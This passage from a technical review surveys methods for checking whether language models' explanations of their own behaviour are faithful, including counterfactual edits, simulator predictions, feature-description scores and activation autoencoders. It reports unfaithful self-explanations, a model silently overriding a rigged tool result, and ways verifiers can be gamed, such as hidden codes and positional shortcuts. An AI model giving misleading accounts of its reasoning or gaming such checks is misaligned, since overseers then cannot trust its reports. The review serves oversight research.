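| 45, high-school diploma | 0.11 | Over $50,000 |
| 28, bachelor's degree | 0.11 | Under $50,000 |
| 40, master's degree | 0.21 | Over $50,000 |
| 50, doctorate | 0.31 | Over $50,000 |

The overseer discards the two invalid edits and returns the closest valid one, the 38-year-old. This is a better explanation than a typical valid edit, and it guarantees that the closest input that flips the prediction is at most 0.06 away. More draws can lower that bound but never raise it. Unlike a reward model's score, this score can't diverge from what it measures, because the overseer calculates the distance directly and observes the flip by re-running the model.

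There is no matching bound in the other direction. To certify that the 38-year-old is a minimal edit, the overseer would have to show that every closer input keeps the old prediction. Of the 1,920 inputs, 58 are closer. They include younger people and people with slightly less schooling, who need checking because the model's predictions may not rise steadily with age or schooling. The sample includes only one of the 58. An overseer with no valid edit to start from might have to search all 1,920.

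Binary search is a shortcut when only one feature varies. The prediction changes somewhere between ages 31 and 38, so testing 34, then 32 or 36, and so on, locates a change within three re-runs. If the change is at 34, the bound falls to 0.04, but raising both age and education slightly could still give a closer counterfactual.

Certifying that a change is the smallest possible is infeasible for ordinary text, because a 20-word sentence and a vocabulary of 20,000 words allow about 400,000 edits that replace one word and about 76 billion that replace two. Practical methods estimate the smallest change instead. *ACE* (Guerrero and Rojas, 2025) uses the model's answers so far to estimate its decision boundary statistically and choose the most informative inputs to test next, which approximates the smallest change with fewer runs of the model.

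The results of Mayne and colleagues suggest that the overseer should ask for the smallest edit, then re-run the model and discard the edits that fail. When models were asked for the smallest change, between 50% and 63% of their valid edits were exactly minimal, depending on the task. Without that request, fewer than one in ten valid edits were exactly minimal on the income task, and almost none were on the other tasks.

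The study took one edit per input, so we don't know how many draws this would take. With sampling turned on, 15.5% of Llama's smallest edits on the income task were valid. If that rate were the same for everyone, ten draws would include a valid edit 81% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because the valid edits came mostly from people who were already close to the boundary. For someone far from it, the model may make the same too-small change ten times.

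Choosing the closest valid edit also favours edits that changed the model's answer by chance, because it picks inputs near the decision boundary, where the answers are least stable. The overseer should re-run the model on the chosen edit several times, preferably with the question reworded, before relying on it.

### The same filter on real text

*iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) uses a first-pass filter of this kind. A language model edits a text to explain a separate classifier's prediction, and the classifier then labels the edited text. If the classifier gives the intended new label, the system returns the edit. Otherwise the language model gets feedback on the failed attempt and tries again, for up to five more rounds.

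The classifier was BERT, a small language model from 2018, trained separately for each task. The tasks were judging film reviews as positive or negative, sorting news articles into four topics, and deciding how two sentences from the SNLI dataset relate. For SNLI, the system edited either the first or second sentence. The table shows how often edits by the smallest generator, OLMo2-7B, changed the classifier's answer.

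| Method | Film reviews | News | SNLI, first sentence | SNLI, second sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 58.5% | 30.8% | 30.5% | 40.4% |
| Retries without feedback | 96.4% | 74.2% | 50.8% | 77.8% |
| Retries, random words named as important | 97.0% | 79.4% | 67.2% | 76.4% |
| Retries with the generator's own critique | 98.4% | 73.5% | 63.8% | 77.0% |

The first row comes from an earlier method with a different prompt, so the comparison is rough. Still, most of the improvement seems to come from re-running the classifier and trying again. Feedback added much less, and naming random words as important helped about as much as informed advice.

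Stopping at the first success was important, because later versions often no longer flipped the model's prediction when the researchers let the generator keep revising a valid edit. After the fourth round, the edits also moved away from the original text faster, so Wang and colleagues suggest three or four rounds where closeness matters. Each attempt revises the last, unlike the independent draws of a simple filter, so a late success tends to be a larger edit.

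With Llama 3.3 70B as the generator, single attempts at editing the news articles changed the topic 42% of the time, and the edited articles had an average similarity of 0.71 to the originals, on a scale where 1 means the same. With retries and all the kinds of feedback combined, 97.5% of the edits succeeded, but similarity fell to 0.46. The generator can therefore pass the check by writing a different article.

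Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, guard against this by counting only explanations that change a fixed number of words, usually one. They had two older models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, explain their own classifications. Under this limit, the larger model's edits changed its classification of a tweet's mood only 30% of the time.

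They then trained the models on explanations built from tests of the models' own behaviour. For each text, they hid one word at a time to find the one whose removal most reduced the probability of the model's answer, then had the model replace that word with one that suited the next most likely answer. After training, 60% of the larger model's one-word edits flipped its judgement of tweets. The share of edits that flipped its answer rose from 5% to 42% for news topics but fell slightly for sentence pairs, from 24% to 19%. Training on the correct answers to the classification tasks gave no such improvement, so the gain came from learning about the model's own behaviour rather than from getting better at the tasks.

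### Do larger models explain themselves better?

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, reach a more hopeful result than Mayne and colleagues. They had ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, classify a text, edit it as little as possible so that their own answer would change, and then classify the edited version. The models did this for film reviews and for a yes-or-no version of the sentence-pair task.

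The share of edits that flipped the answer rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. On film reviews, the smallest Llama model succeeded 4% of the time and the largest 89%. Larger models also made more of their changes to words that people had marked as evidence for the right answer.

The two studies' results are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. Much of the rise with model size that Kalyvas and colleagues found comes from models too small to do the task at all. On film reviews, with the basic prompt, Llama's score rose from 3% at 1 billion parameters to 80% at 8 billion, but only to 82% at 70 billion. Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between a model's ability and its success, but the smallest model they tested had 27 billion parameters.

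The tasks also demand different knowledge. To change its verdict on a bad review, a model can write a good review, which takes skill with language and very little knowledge of itself. An example in Kalyvas and colleagues' prompts turns a "dull, predictable" film that "failed to engage the audience" into an "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising" one, which would change almost any reader's verdict. On the income task, it is common knowledge that pay tends to rise with age and education, but the model needs knowledge of itself to identify the age at which its own prediction changes.

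Kalyvas and colleagues also didn't measure how far the edits overshot. They measured how much of the original text survived, and they note that this doesn't establish that the edits were the smallest possible. So although their prompts asked for minimal edits, their flip rates are more comparable to Mayne and colleagues' results for edits of any size.

In a variant of the experiment, the model first listed the words responsible for its prediction and then edited only those. This made the explanations look better. In 15 of 20 comparisons, this prompt produced the edits closest to the original, and in 15 it produced the edits that best matched the evidence people had marked. The flip rate barely changed on average, from 62% to 63%, but it fell on both tasks for each of the three largest Qwen models. For the 32-billion-parameter model on film reviews, the share of changes that matched human-marked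 evidence rose from 43% to 60%, while the flip rate fell from 92% to 82%.

An overseer who chose between the two prompts by reading the explanations would have picked the one that produced less accurate descriptions of this model. Agreement with human evidence measures plausibility, and only re-running the model showed the lower accuracy.

### Letting another model judge the flip

Re-running a large model many times can be slow, but substituting another model is a poor way to verify claims about the first, even when both do the task well. In one setting of the *iFlip* experiments, OLMo2-7B's edits changed the topic BERT assigned to 78% of news articles, while the same edits changed the topic assigned by RoBERTa, a classifier of a similar design, for only 55%. For film reviews, the figures were 96% and 90%.

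Someone has to judge the edited text on its merits to decide whether the right answer has changed, and another model can help with that. If an edit turns a bad review into a good one, a competent model should change its verdict, so the flip reveals little about its reasons. If the edit leaves the right answer the same, as adding "greyish" to describe a building did, a flip shows that something is wrong.

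Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Truth or Twist?*, tested how well models do this. Five models edited news articles, film reviews and sentence pairs to try to change their true labels. Another step had 15 models judge whether the labels had changed, and the researchers compared these verdicts with those of 90 people. The best judges came from a different model family from the model that wrote the edits and had not been trained on the task. Judges trained on the task classified ordinary texts most accurately but often agreed poorly with people about the edited ones, which can be awkward mixtures of the old meaning and the new.

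Even the best judges' estimates of the share of labels that had changed differed from people's by about 23 percentage points on average. Some of that gap may come from inconsistency among the people, who agreed with each other only moderately. But the error is large compared with that of asking the explained model for its new answer, which is nearly exact.

### Contradicting an explanation

Many explanations don't name a changed input, so there is nothing obvious to re-run. *FaithLM* makes one by contradicting the explanation. Its example is a model that answers "No" when asked whether the positive poles of two magnets can pull each other closer. The test has these steps:

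1. A second model explains the answer: similar poles push each other away.
2. It then writes the opposite, that similar poles pull each other closer.
3. The system adds this false statement to the question and asks the first model again.
4. The more the answer shifts, the higher the explanation scores. Here it changes to "Yes".

If the score is low, the second model gets the earlier explanations with their scores and writes a new one. The loop ends when the answer flips or after about 20 rounds. The models being explained were two small, older ones, and scores rose over these rounds on all three sets of questions. Automatic classifiers judged up to 86% of a sample of the contradictions to be real opposites on one set and 82% on another, so some of the tests did not use a real contradiction.

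*FaithLM* includes a theoretical argument that the score is a sound measure of faithfulness. But adding a false statement not only removes a reason but also gives the model new information, which may change its answer whether or not the first answer relied on the opposite. For example, the contradiction of the useless explanation "This person earns less than $50,000" is "This person earns more than $50,000", and any model that uses the prompt will probably change its prediction. A restatement of the answer would then get a top score. Since the loop searches for high scores, it could drift towards explanations that nearly state the answer.

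### Inserting words

An explanation can always pass the insertion test from the "greyish" example by repeating the whole input. Siegel and colleagues found a milder form of this when they tested Llama 2 models on three sets of questions. The largest model's explanations failed the insertion test 24% of the time on ECQA, a set of commonsense questions, which was the lowest rate of the three sets. But these explanations tended to be wordy and to repeat much of the question, so they often mentioned the inserted words whether or not those words had affected the model's answer.

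The test also treats every flip alike and ignores everything else. A word that moves an answer's probability from 49% to 51% counts as important, while one that moves it from 1% to 49% doesn't. Siegel and colleagues therefore measure the total shift in the model's probabilities. If P and Q are the probabilities of each answer before and after the insertion, the shift is

½ × the sum of |P − Q| over all the answers

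With two possible answers, the shift is 0.02 for the first word and 0.48 for the second. They then calculate the correlation between the size of the shift and whether the explanation mentions the word. To score well, explanations have to mention the words that mattered and leave out the ones that didn't, so an explanation that just repeats the input doesn't score well. The correlation was only 0.08 for ECQA and 0.41 for sentence pairs, even though the sentence-pair explanations had failed the original test more often (29% of the time).

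This fixes the measurement, but the overseer still can't use it to filter individual explanations. A correlation describes a whole set of explanations, so it can show that one model or prompt explains itself better than another, but not which of ten replies to keep. It also still counts a mention of the word when the explanation dismisses that word. Repeating the input wouldn't help in the prediction test that Mayne and colleagues used in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, because the observers who predict the model's answers have already seen the question.

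## Explanations checked by predicting the model's behaviour

An overseer can also test explanations that don't name a changed input. A second model, called the simulator, reads the explanation and predicts how the first model will answer a new question. The first model then answers that question in a fresh conversation, and the explanation passes if the prediction is right. An explanation's simulatability is how well it lets a reader make such predictions.

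### Why the test needs a baseline

Simulators often predict the model's behaviour correctly without any explanation, so researchers have them predict twice. The first prediction uses only the original question and answer, and the second also uses the explanation. The explanation's contribution is the difference in accuracy between the two.

Suppose the income model has predicted under $50,000 for the 28-year-old with a high-school diploma, and a simulator has to predict the model's answers for five other people. Without an explanation, the simulator predicts under $50,000 for all five. The answers in this example are invented.

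| New person | Model's answer | Prediction without explanation | Told "pay is low early in a career" | Told "people without a degree earn less" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24, high-school diploma | Under | Under | Under | Under |
| 31, high-school diploma | Under | Under | Under | Under |
| 28, bachelor's degree | Under | Under | Under | Over |
| 28, doctorate | Under | Under | Under | Over |
| 45, high-school diploma | Over | Under | Over | Under |
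| Correct | | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

With a vague explanation, such as "this profile suggests a modest income", the simulator would still predict four out of five answers correctly. Someone who saw only the 80% accuracy might think the explanation was good, although it hadn't improved the predictions.

A high baseline leaves little room for improvement, so Mayne and colleagues, in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

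normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

This is 100% for the explanation about careers, zero for the vague one and −200% for the one about degrees.

An earlier version of the test, in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020), had the simulator predict the answer to the original question, so an explanation could help simply by revealing that answer. To correct for this, the researchers grouped explanations by whether the simulator could get the answer from the explanation alone, measured the gain in prediction accuracy within each group and averaged the results across groups. The later version avoids the simplest form of this leak by asking a new question and showing the simulator the original answer both with and without the explanation.

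### Training on the simulator's verdicts

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, turned the test into a training method. The explanations were chains of thought that open models from OpenAI and Alibaba wrote before choosing between two answers. The method has five steps:

1. Build pairs of questions. In a cue pair, the original question contains a cue, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours one answer, and the new question is the same without the cue. In a general pair, a language model writes a related question. For example, a question about which organisms appear first after a forest fire becomes one about which appear last. The researchers keep only related questions on which the model and the simulator disagree, so the simulator can't rely on its own knowledge.
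2. Have the model answer both questions. It answers the original once for a cue pair and 16 times for a general pair.
3. Have the simulator predict the answer to the new question, with and without the chain of thought.
4. If no chain of thought passes, have an untrained copy of the model rewrite one. It gets up to ten attempts to write a version from which the simulator predicts correctly. For cue pairs, the rewriter states outright that the cue influenced the answer.
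5. Train the model to make passing chains of thought more likely and failing ones less likely, with extra weight on those that changed the simulator's prediction. Then repeat from step 2, for up to six rounds.

In one example, a woman asked whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last donut, and said she thought it wasn't. The model answered no. Before training, it wrote that eating the donut was a minor matter. After training, it wrote that eating the donut was wrong but that it would adjust its answer to match her view. The simulator could now predict that the model would answer yes if she had not given her opinion.

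### What the training improved

The cues used in training changed the answers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on 35% of questions from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. A simulator that always predicted "no change" would therefore be right 65% of the time. To avoid rewarding this, Hase and Potts take the share of changed answers that the simulator predicts correctly and the share of unchanged answers that it predicts correctly. The score is the square root of their product, so always predicting "no change" scores zero.

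Training raised this score by about 35 points on MMLU and by 31 to 48 points on four other sets of questions. On sentence pairs from SNLI, the simulator caught 12% of influenced answers before training and 87% after, with false alarms below 3%. The simulator's score without the chain of thought barely changed, so the improvement came from what the model wrote.

The false alarms matter because a model can learn to report an influence whether or not there was one. Karvonen and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to explain its own odd behaviour, then asked it why it had agreed with a user's opinion. Its explanations cited the opinion 84% of the time when the opinion had changed its answer, and 82% of the time when it had not.

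On general pairs, Hase and Potts report that the simulator's accuracy rose by about 2 points, but not all of this gain came from better explanations. On two of the four sets, the simulator also improved without the chain of thought, because training had changed the model's answers. On the other two, the contribution of the chain of thought rose from 1.5 points to 2.4 and 3.0. There was no gain on MMLU. Karvonen and colleagues cite the gap between 35 points with planted cues and 2 on general pairs as evidence that results with planted cues may overstate how well such methods work in general.

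The training also largely failed on cues against an answer, such as a hidden comment marking an option as incorrect. For Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, the score rose from 34% to 72% on cues for an answer, but only from 53% to 57% on cues against one. The model learned the training examples perfectly but did not generalise from them.

Rewriting was about five times as efficient as reinforcement learning alone, which depends on the model producing a passing chain of thought by itself. With rewriting, the score reached 78% in two hours, while reinforcement learning with eight samples per question took more than ten. Rewriting also scored higher on cues the model had not seen in training, at 81% compared with about 67%.

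### What best-of-eight achieves

Hase and Potts also give typical figures for the start of training, which are direct evidence on filtering explanations.

| | General pairs | Cue pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A single chain of thought passes | 75% | 80% |
| At least one of eight passes | 85% | not given |
| Remaining failures that rewriting rescues | 50% | 90% |
| Questions with a passing version in the end | 92.5% | 98% |

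All eight chains of thought fail on 15% of questions. If each had an independent 75% chance of passing, this would happen on only one question in 65,000, so failures are concentrated on certain questions, as they are in mathematics. Drawing seven extra samples removes only two fifths of the failures, and rewriting removes half of the rest.

These rates measure how often explanations pass the simulator, which is a much weaker property than faithfulness. A pass means that one simulator correctly predicted which of two answers the model would give to one new question. The explanation probably contributed little to most of the passes, since the chain of thought initially added only 1.5 points to the simulator's accuracy on the two sets where training later increased that gain.

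Some explanations also pass by luck. If useless explanations made the simulator guess at random, at least one of eight would pass 99.6% of the time. Real simulators are less random, but part of the rise from 75% to 85% could come from wording that happened to push the simulator towards the right answer. Rewriting has the same problem, because it allows ten attempts to find such wording. A rewritten chain of thought also can't have caused the original answer, because the model wrote it afterwards.

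Testing an explanation on more new questions makes it less likely to pass by luck. If it has to predict at least nine of ten answers, a random guesser passes 1% of the time, and the chance that at least one of eight useless explanations passes is about 8%. An overseer should test the chosen explanation on questions that weren't used to choose it. Scoring an explanation requires running the model on the new questions, so the overseer already knows those answers, and the explanation is useful only if it also predicts answers that nobody has collected.

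A failed prediction can also be ambiguous. In one pair of questions, a man with a backpack was looking at white objects on the ground, and the model had to judge whether it followed that he was hiking. It answered no, explaining that he might be on a street. The second question put him on a mountain trail, so the simulator predicted that the answer would change. The model still answered no, this time explaining that he might just be standing there. Hase and Potts call the first explanation unfaithful because the location was not decisive. The explanation did lead the simulator to a wrong prediction, but the location could still have been one of two real reasons for the first answer, each sufficient on its own.

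### Do ordinary explanations help?

The best evidence that explanations help predict a model's behaviour comes from Mayne and colleagues, who tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets. Each pair had an original case and a new one, which was a real record that differed from the original in at most two features. Every model's explanations improved predictions on average, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11 to 37% of the gain needed for perfect prediction. Across datasets, this share ranged from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes. It could not have reached 100%, because the models sometimes answer the same question differently. For Qwen3-32B, the limit was 78%, and its explanations achieved 36%.

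On the income task, explanations were more likely to mislead all five simulators when the new person had a different education level or occupation, but not when the person differed in sex, race or age. The explanations therefore seem to have poorly described how the models used the most relevant features, rather than hidden a bias.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, used yes-or-no questions that require background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Explanations raised accuracy at predicting the model's answers by about 30 percentage points for a weak simulator and 15 for a stronger one. These figures probably overstate how much the simulators learned. The simulators could decline to guess, and the weak one's accuracy without explanations was at most about 40%, below the 50% expected from random guessing, which suggests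 that declining counted as an error. Part of the gain may therefore have come from simulators guessing more often.

The results for people were much weaker. Across 28 participants, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. One participant switched from a right prediction to a wrong one after reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. The participant took this to mean the model would call police work dangerous. The simulator was also a poor substitute for the participants, since its predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time.

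Karvonen and colleagues tested explanations of odd behaviour in open-ended conversations. Five simulators read a conversation and predicted whether a given edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. The model's own explanation did not improve their predictions. After the researchers trained models to explain such behaviour, the explanations helped weak simulators but made strong ones worse, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong.

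In one of their cases, a model had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, and in its chain of thought it cited the show's popularity. When the researchers moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 attempts. Anyone who believed the stated reason would have predicted that the order wouldn't matter.

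The difference in tasks probably explains much of the disagreement. A patient or employee record has a handful of features, so an explanation that names two or three has a good chance of including one that matters. A long conversation contains many more possible causes of the model's behaviour. Strong simulators can also infer a lot from the conversation alone, so the explanation adds less. An overseer can reasonably expect some help from explanations of the income model, but should expect little when asking a chatbot why it did something strange.

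### Choosing the new questions

If a new question is almost a paraphrase of the original, the simulator can repeat the original answer and any explanation will pass. Even a perfect explanation may not help if the new question is too distant from the original. Mayne and colleagues cite an example in which a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. The new question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The simulator can't answer it without the model's estimate of the bill's weight, which wasn't needed to explain the original answer.

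Hase and Potts found a related problem when they put the cue in the new question instead of the original. The model's explanation then had to predict which cue would appear and how the model would respond to it, and it often covered the wrong cue. This may be why the gains on general pairs were so small, since the new question can differ in ways the model can't predict.

### Simulators that already know the answer

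A simulator can ignore the explanation and solve the task itself. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, tested this with classifiers that sort texts, for example biographies by profession. They chose test texts that the classifier got wrong half the time, so a simulator that always gave the correct label would score 50%. Simulators given only the task and the category names scored above 70% on several datasets, so they were making many of the same mistakes as the classifier. Explanations added little for three of the four simulators and did not help the fourth.

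Replacing the category names with labels such as "Class_1" stops the simulator from solving the task directly. But an explanation that only listed which profession each label stood for then scored higher than every real method, even though it revealed nothing about how the classifier worked.

Poché and colleagues recommend testing on more of the model's errors, using several simulators, and including a deliberately uninformative explanation that leaks the labels as a baseline. If a real explanation doesn't score higher than this baseline, its score is not evidence that it describes the model.

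### Predicting without the real reason

An explanation can improve predictions without describing why the model answered as it did. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The normalised gain was 30 to 36% with a model's own explanations and 28 to 33% with the replacements. They take the difference as evidence that models have some private information about themselves. Still, the replacements produced about nine tenths of the gain, although they came from models with no access to the original model's workings. Karvonen and colleagues found no sign of private information in their test, where a model trained on records of another model's behaviour predicted that behaviour as well as the other model did.

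Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found something similar with questions about short passages. A small Llama model's chain of thought raised the accuracy of predictions about that model's answers by 24.0 percentage points, and about other models' answers by 18.2. Explanations written after the answer raised it by only 3 to 4 points for the same model. In one case, the chain of thought helped by describing the passage. It stated that the passage never mentioned an Office of Eastern Medicine, so when the new question asked when that office was founded, the simulator correctly predicted that the model would give no date.

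Explanations like this work because capable models mostly answer alike, so a good account of the task predicts most of their answers. Such explanations will fail when a model has an unusual reason for its answer, and an overseer looking for hidden reasons most needs to find those cases.

Passing this check is stronger evidence when only a true explanation would predict well. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained a model to imitate flips of named coins, each with its own bias, and then to state biases that predict its own flips. They measured how closely the stated biases matched the model's flips using R², which is 1 for perfect reports and 0 for reports no better than always giving the average. For ten coins left out of the second stage of training, R² rose from 0.24 to 0.64. The stated biases matched the coins' true biases about as well.

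Pres and colleagues also applied the method to the rules that models give for refusing requests. In one example, a Llama model said it would not produce discriminatory content, then agreed to argue that people should ignore non-western thinkers. Training the explanations to fit the behaviour raised another model's accuracy in predicting refusals from 36% to 92%. They also trained the behaviour to fit the stated rules, which cut the failure rate on a set of harmful requests from 15.0% to 0.5%. This made the model safer, but any rule that became accurate through this training was inaccurate when the model first stated it.

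## Explanations of internal activations checked by reconstruction

Explanations from another model predicted a model's answers nearly as well as its own explanations did, so researchers can learn little about what happened inside the model from a correct prediction. They can look inside directly by recording every number the model computes. But readers can't interpret the raw numbers, so someone has to describe them in words and then check the description.

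A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At every token, each layer passes a list of numbers, often thousands long, to the next layer. This list is called an activation, and it holds what the model has computed so far.

### Describing one neuron or feature at a time

The older method describes small parts of a model, such as neurons and features. A neuron is a single unit that outputs one number at each token, and a feature is a pattern across a whole activation. Researchers usually find features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few patterns out of a large collection.

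In 2023, OpenAI researchers used GPT-4 to label neurons in GPT-2, a much older model:

1. They collected passages in which a neuron was most active.
2. GPT-4 read these and proposed a description, such as "city names".
3. A simulator, also GPT-4, read the description and a set of passages, and predicted how active the neuron would be at each token.
4. The description's score was the correlation between the predicted and the real activity.

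Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, write the choice among several descriptions E as a maximisation:

best description = the E with the highest average of corr(real activity, activity predicted from E)

This is best-of-N with the correlation as the score. It tests whether the description predicts when the neuron is active, but not what the neuron does to the model's output. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that the test also can't distinguish a correct label from an incorrect one that fits the passages used equally well. Suppose a neuron responds only to capital cities. If the passages mention no other cities, "city names" scores as well as "capital cities", and the mistake appears only when someone tries a passage about a city that isn't a capital, such as Chicago.

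Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to describe its own features, using existing labels as training examples. Its descriptions scored about 45 out of 100 with the simulator, slightly higher than the labels' 43. A model nearly nine times as large scored 40 on the same features. After the researchers trained a conversion between the two models' activations, the larger model matched the smaller one on features, but not on whole activations. Part of the smaller model's advantage therefore came from receiving activations in its own format.

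### Two audits of description scores

A description's score is useful only if it would be similar on another day with another set of passages. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested this for four common scores:

- Simulation is the correlation described above.
- Detection measures how well a model can pick out the passages that activate the feature.
- Fuzzing measures how well a model can judge whether marked tokens fit the description.
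- Purity measures whether the feature's highest activity falls on passages that match the description.

They changed one part of the procedure at a time and measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. Reliability is 1 if each feature gets the same score every time and around 0 if the scores are unrepeatable. Each cell gives results for two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B.

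| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Model writing the description | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

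Rewording a description barely changes its meaning, so it should barely change its score. The last row is reassuring on this point for every score except fuzzing. The second row is much worse. With a new random draw from the same texts, the ten features with the best simulation scores overlapped with the previous ten about as much as two random sets would. The mean score over all features doesn't reveal this, because it hardly changes.

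Some of the variation between collections of texts may be real, because a feature for computer code rarely activates on an encyclopedia. But the top ten also changed between two collections of general web text. Together, these choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the design of the sparse autoencoder did, even though researchers often use the scores to compare designs. An overseer who keeps only the features whose descriptions score best is therefore selecting them partly by chance.

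Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found a different fault in fuzzing scores stored on Neuronpedia, a website that collects feature descriptions. For examples where a feature is active, the site cuts a window of 17 tokens around the point of highest activity, and this peak is on the ninth token in 91.3% of them. Chen tried a rule that ignores the description and answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked. Its accuracy, averaged over active and inactive examples, was 97.9%, compared with 83.8% for the language models that had read the descriptions.

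The website doesn't store which tokens had marks, so Chen rebuilt the marks from an inferred version of its code. When the inactive examples had random marks instead, the rule's accuracy was 88.0%, not clearly better than the models'. But a second rule, which only counts the marks, wherever they are, reached 96.9%.

OpenAI's 2023 data had a similar weakness, because each neuron's most active passages came first in the file. A rule that predicted activity throughout the first five passages and none afterwards gave a correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulator. Chen found this rule after looking at the data, so its advantage may be somewhat inflated.

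The scoring models may not have exploited these shortcuts. In the few stored items where the position of the marks suggested the wrong answer, the models seldom chose it. Training on such items is riskier. A small scorer that Chen trained on the website's examples lost 63% of its score on ordinary text, and a version trained without descriptions did 83% as well as the one trained with them.

Chen's remedy is to cut passages from ordinary text at random points and repeat the test with the descriptions shuffled between features. On 49 features, a commercial model called Jev reached a correlation of 0.331 when given the right descriptions and 0.013 when given shuffled ones. So descriptions of features can carry information, and comparing the two scores shows how much of a result comes from them. The shuffled descriptions serve the same purpose as the deliberately uninformative explanation that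 Poché and colleagues recommend for predictions of behaviour.

### Turning an activation into text and back

Labelling features one by one leaves the overseer with a long list of labels for every token. In May 2026, Anthropic introduced a method that describes a whole activation in a few short paragraphs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, turns an activation into text. The second, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation. Training works like this:

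1. The model reads a passage, and the researchers take its activation h at one token, from a layer around two thirds of the way through. They scale it to length 1.
2. They insert h into the verbalizer's prompt where a word would normally go, and the verbalizer writes a description.
3. The reconstructor reads only the description and produces its best guess, ĥ.
4. The squared distance between h and ĥ is the error. The reconstructor learns to reduce it, and reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer's low-error descriptions more likely.

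The quantity that both copies learn to minimise is

error = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

To make this easier to interpret, the researchers compare it with the error from ignoring the description and always guessing the average activation:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − error / (average of ‖h − average activation‖²)

If guessing the average gave an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor reduced it to 0.15, the fraction would be 0.7. The trained systems reached between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models.

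The verbalizer is the generator and the reconstructor is the verifier. Nobody has to know what an activation means to check its explanation, because the reconstruction is compared with the activation itself. This makes the method appealing, since it can reveal things that no one thought to ask about.

### What the reward leaves out

The reconstruction error compares the original activation with the reconstructed one, without checking the description itself. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "mouse" for every activation about rabbits and "rabbit" for every activation about mice. The reconstructor would learn to swap them back, and the error would be just as low. Most verifiers in earlier sections stayed fixed while the generator was trained, but the reconstructor is trained alongside the verbalizer and can adapt to whatever code the verbalizer uses.

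Two additions keep the text readable. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers train both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of what a model might be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. They then penalise the verbalizer for drifting too far from that style. In early runs without the summaries, some descriptions became garbled even as the fraction of variance explained went up.

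Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for hidden codes in the descriptions. They paraphrased them, shuffled their points and translated them into French, and the reconstructions got only slightly worse. So the reconstructor mostly relies on the ordinary meaning of the text. The text could still be false, because these changes would preserve any false claims in it.

Šekrst and Geld distinguish between identifying an activation and explaining it. A description can have enough information to pick out an activation and still be wrong about what the activation represents or does, just as "Turn left at the bank" can get a driver to the right corner even if the bank is now a restaurant.

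### Evidence from audits

The best argument for the method is that its descriptions have led people to findings they could confirm in other ways. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model began its reply in Russian. The prompt included the word "vodka", but the references to Russian started before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne". This led them to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

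In another case, the researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on it. A separate technique, which traces how features influence an output, supported this account.

The researchers also tested whether editing a description could change what the model did. Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activation at the end of that line repeatedly mentioned rabbits. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then ended its line with "mouse" or "house". Replacing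 the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6.

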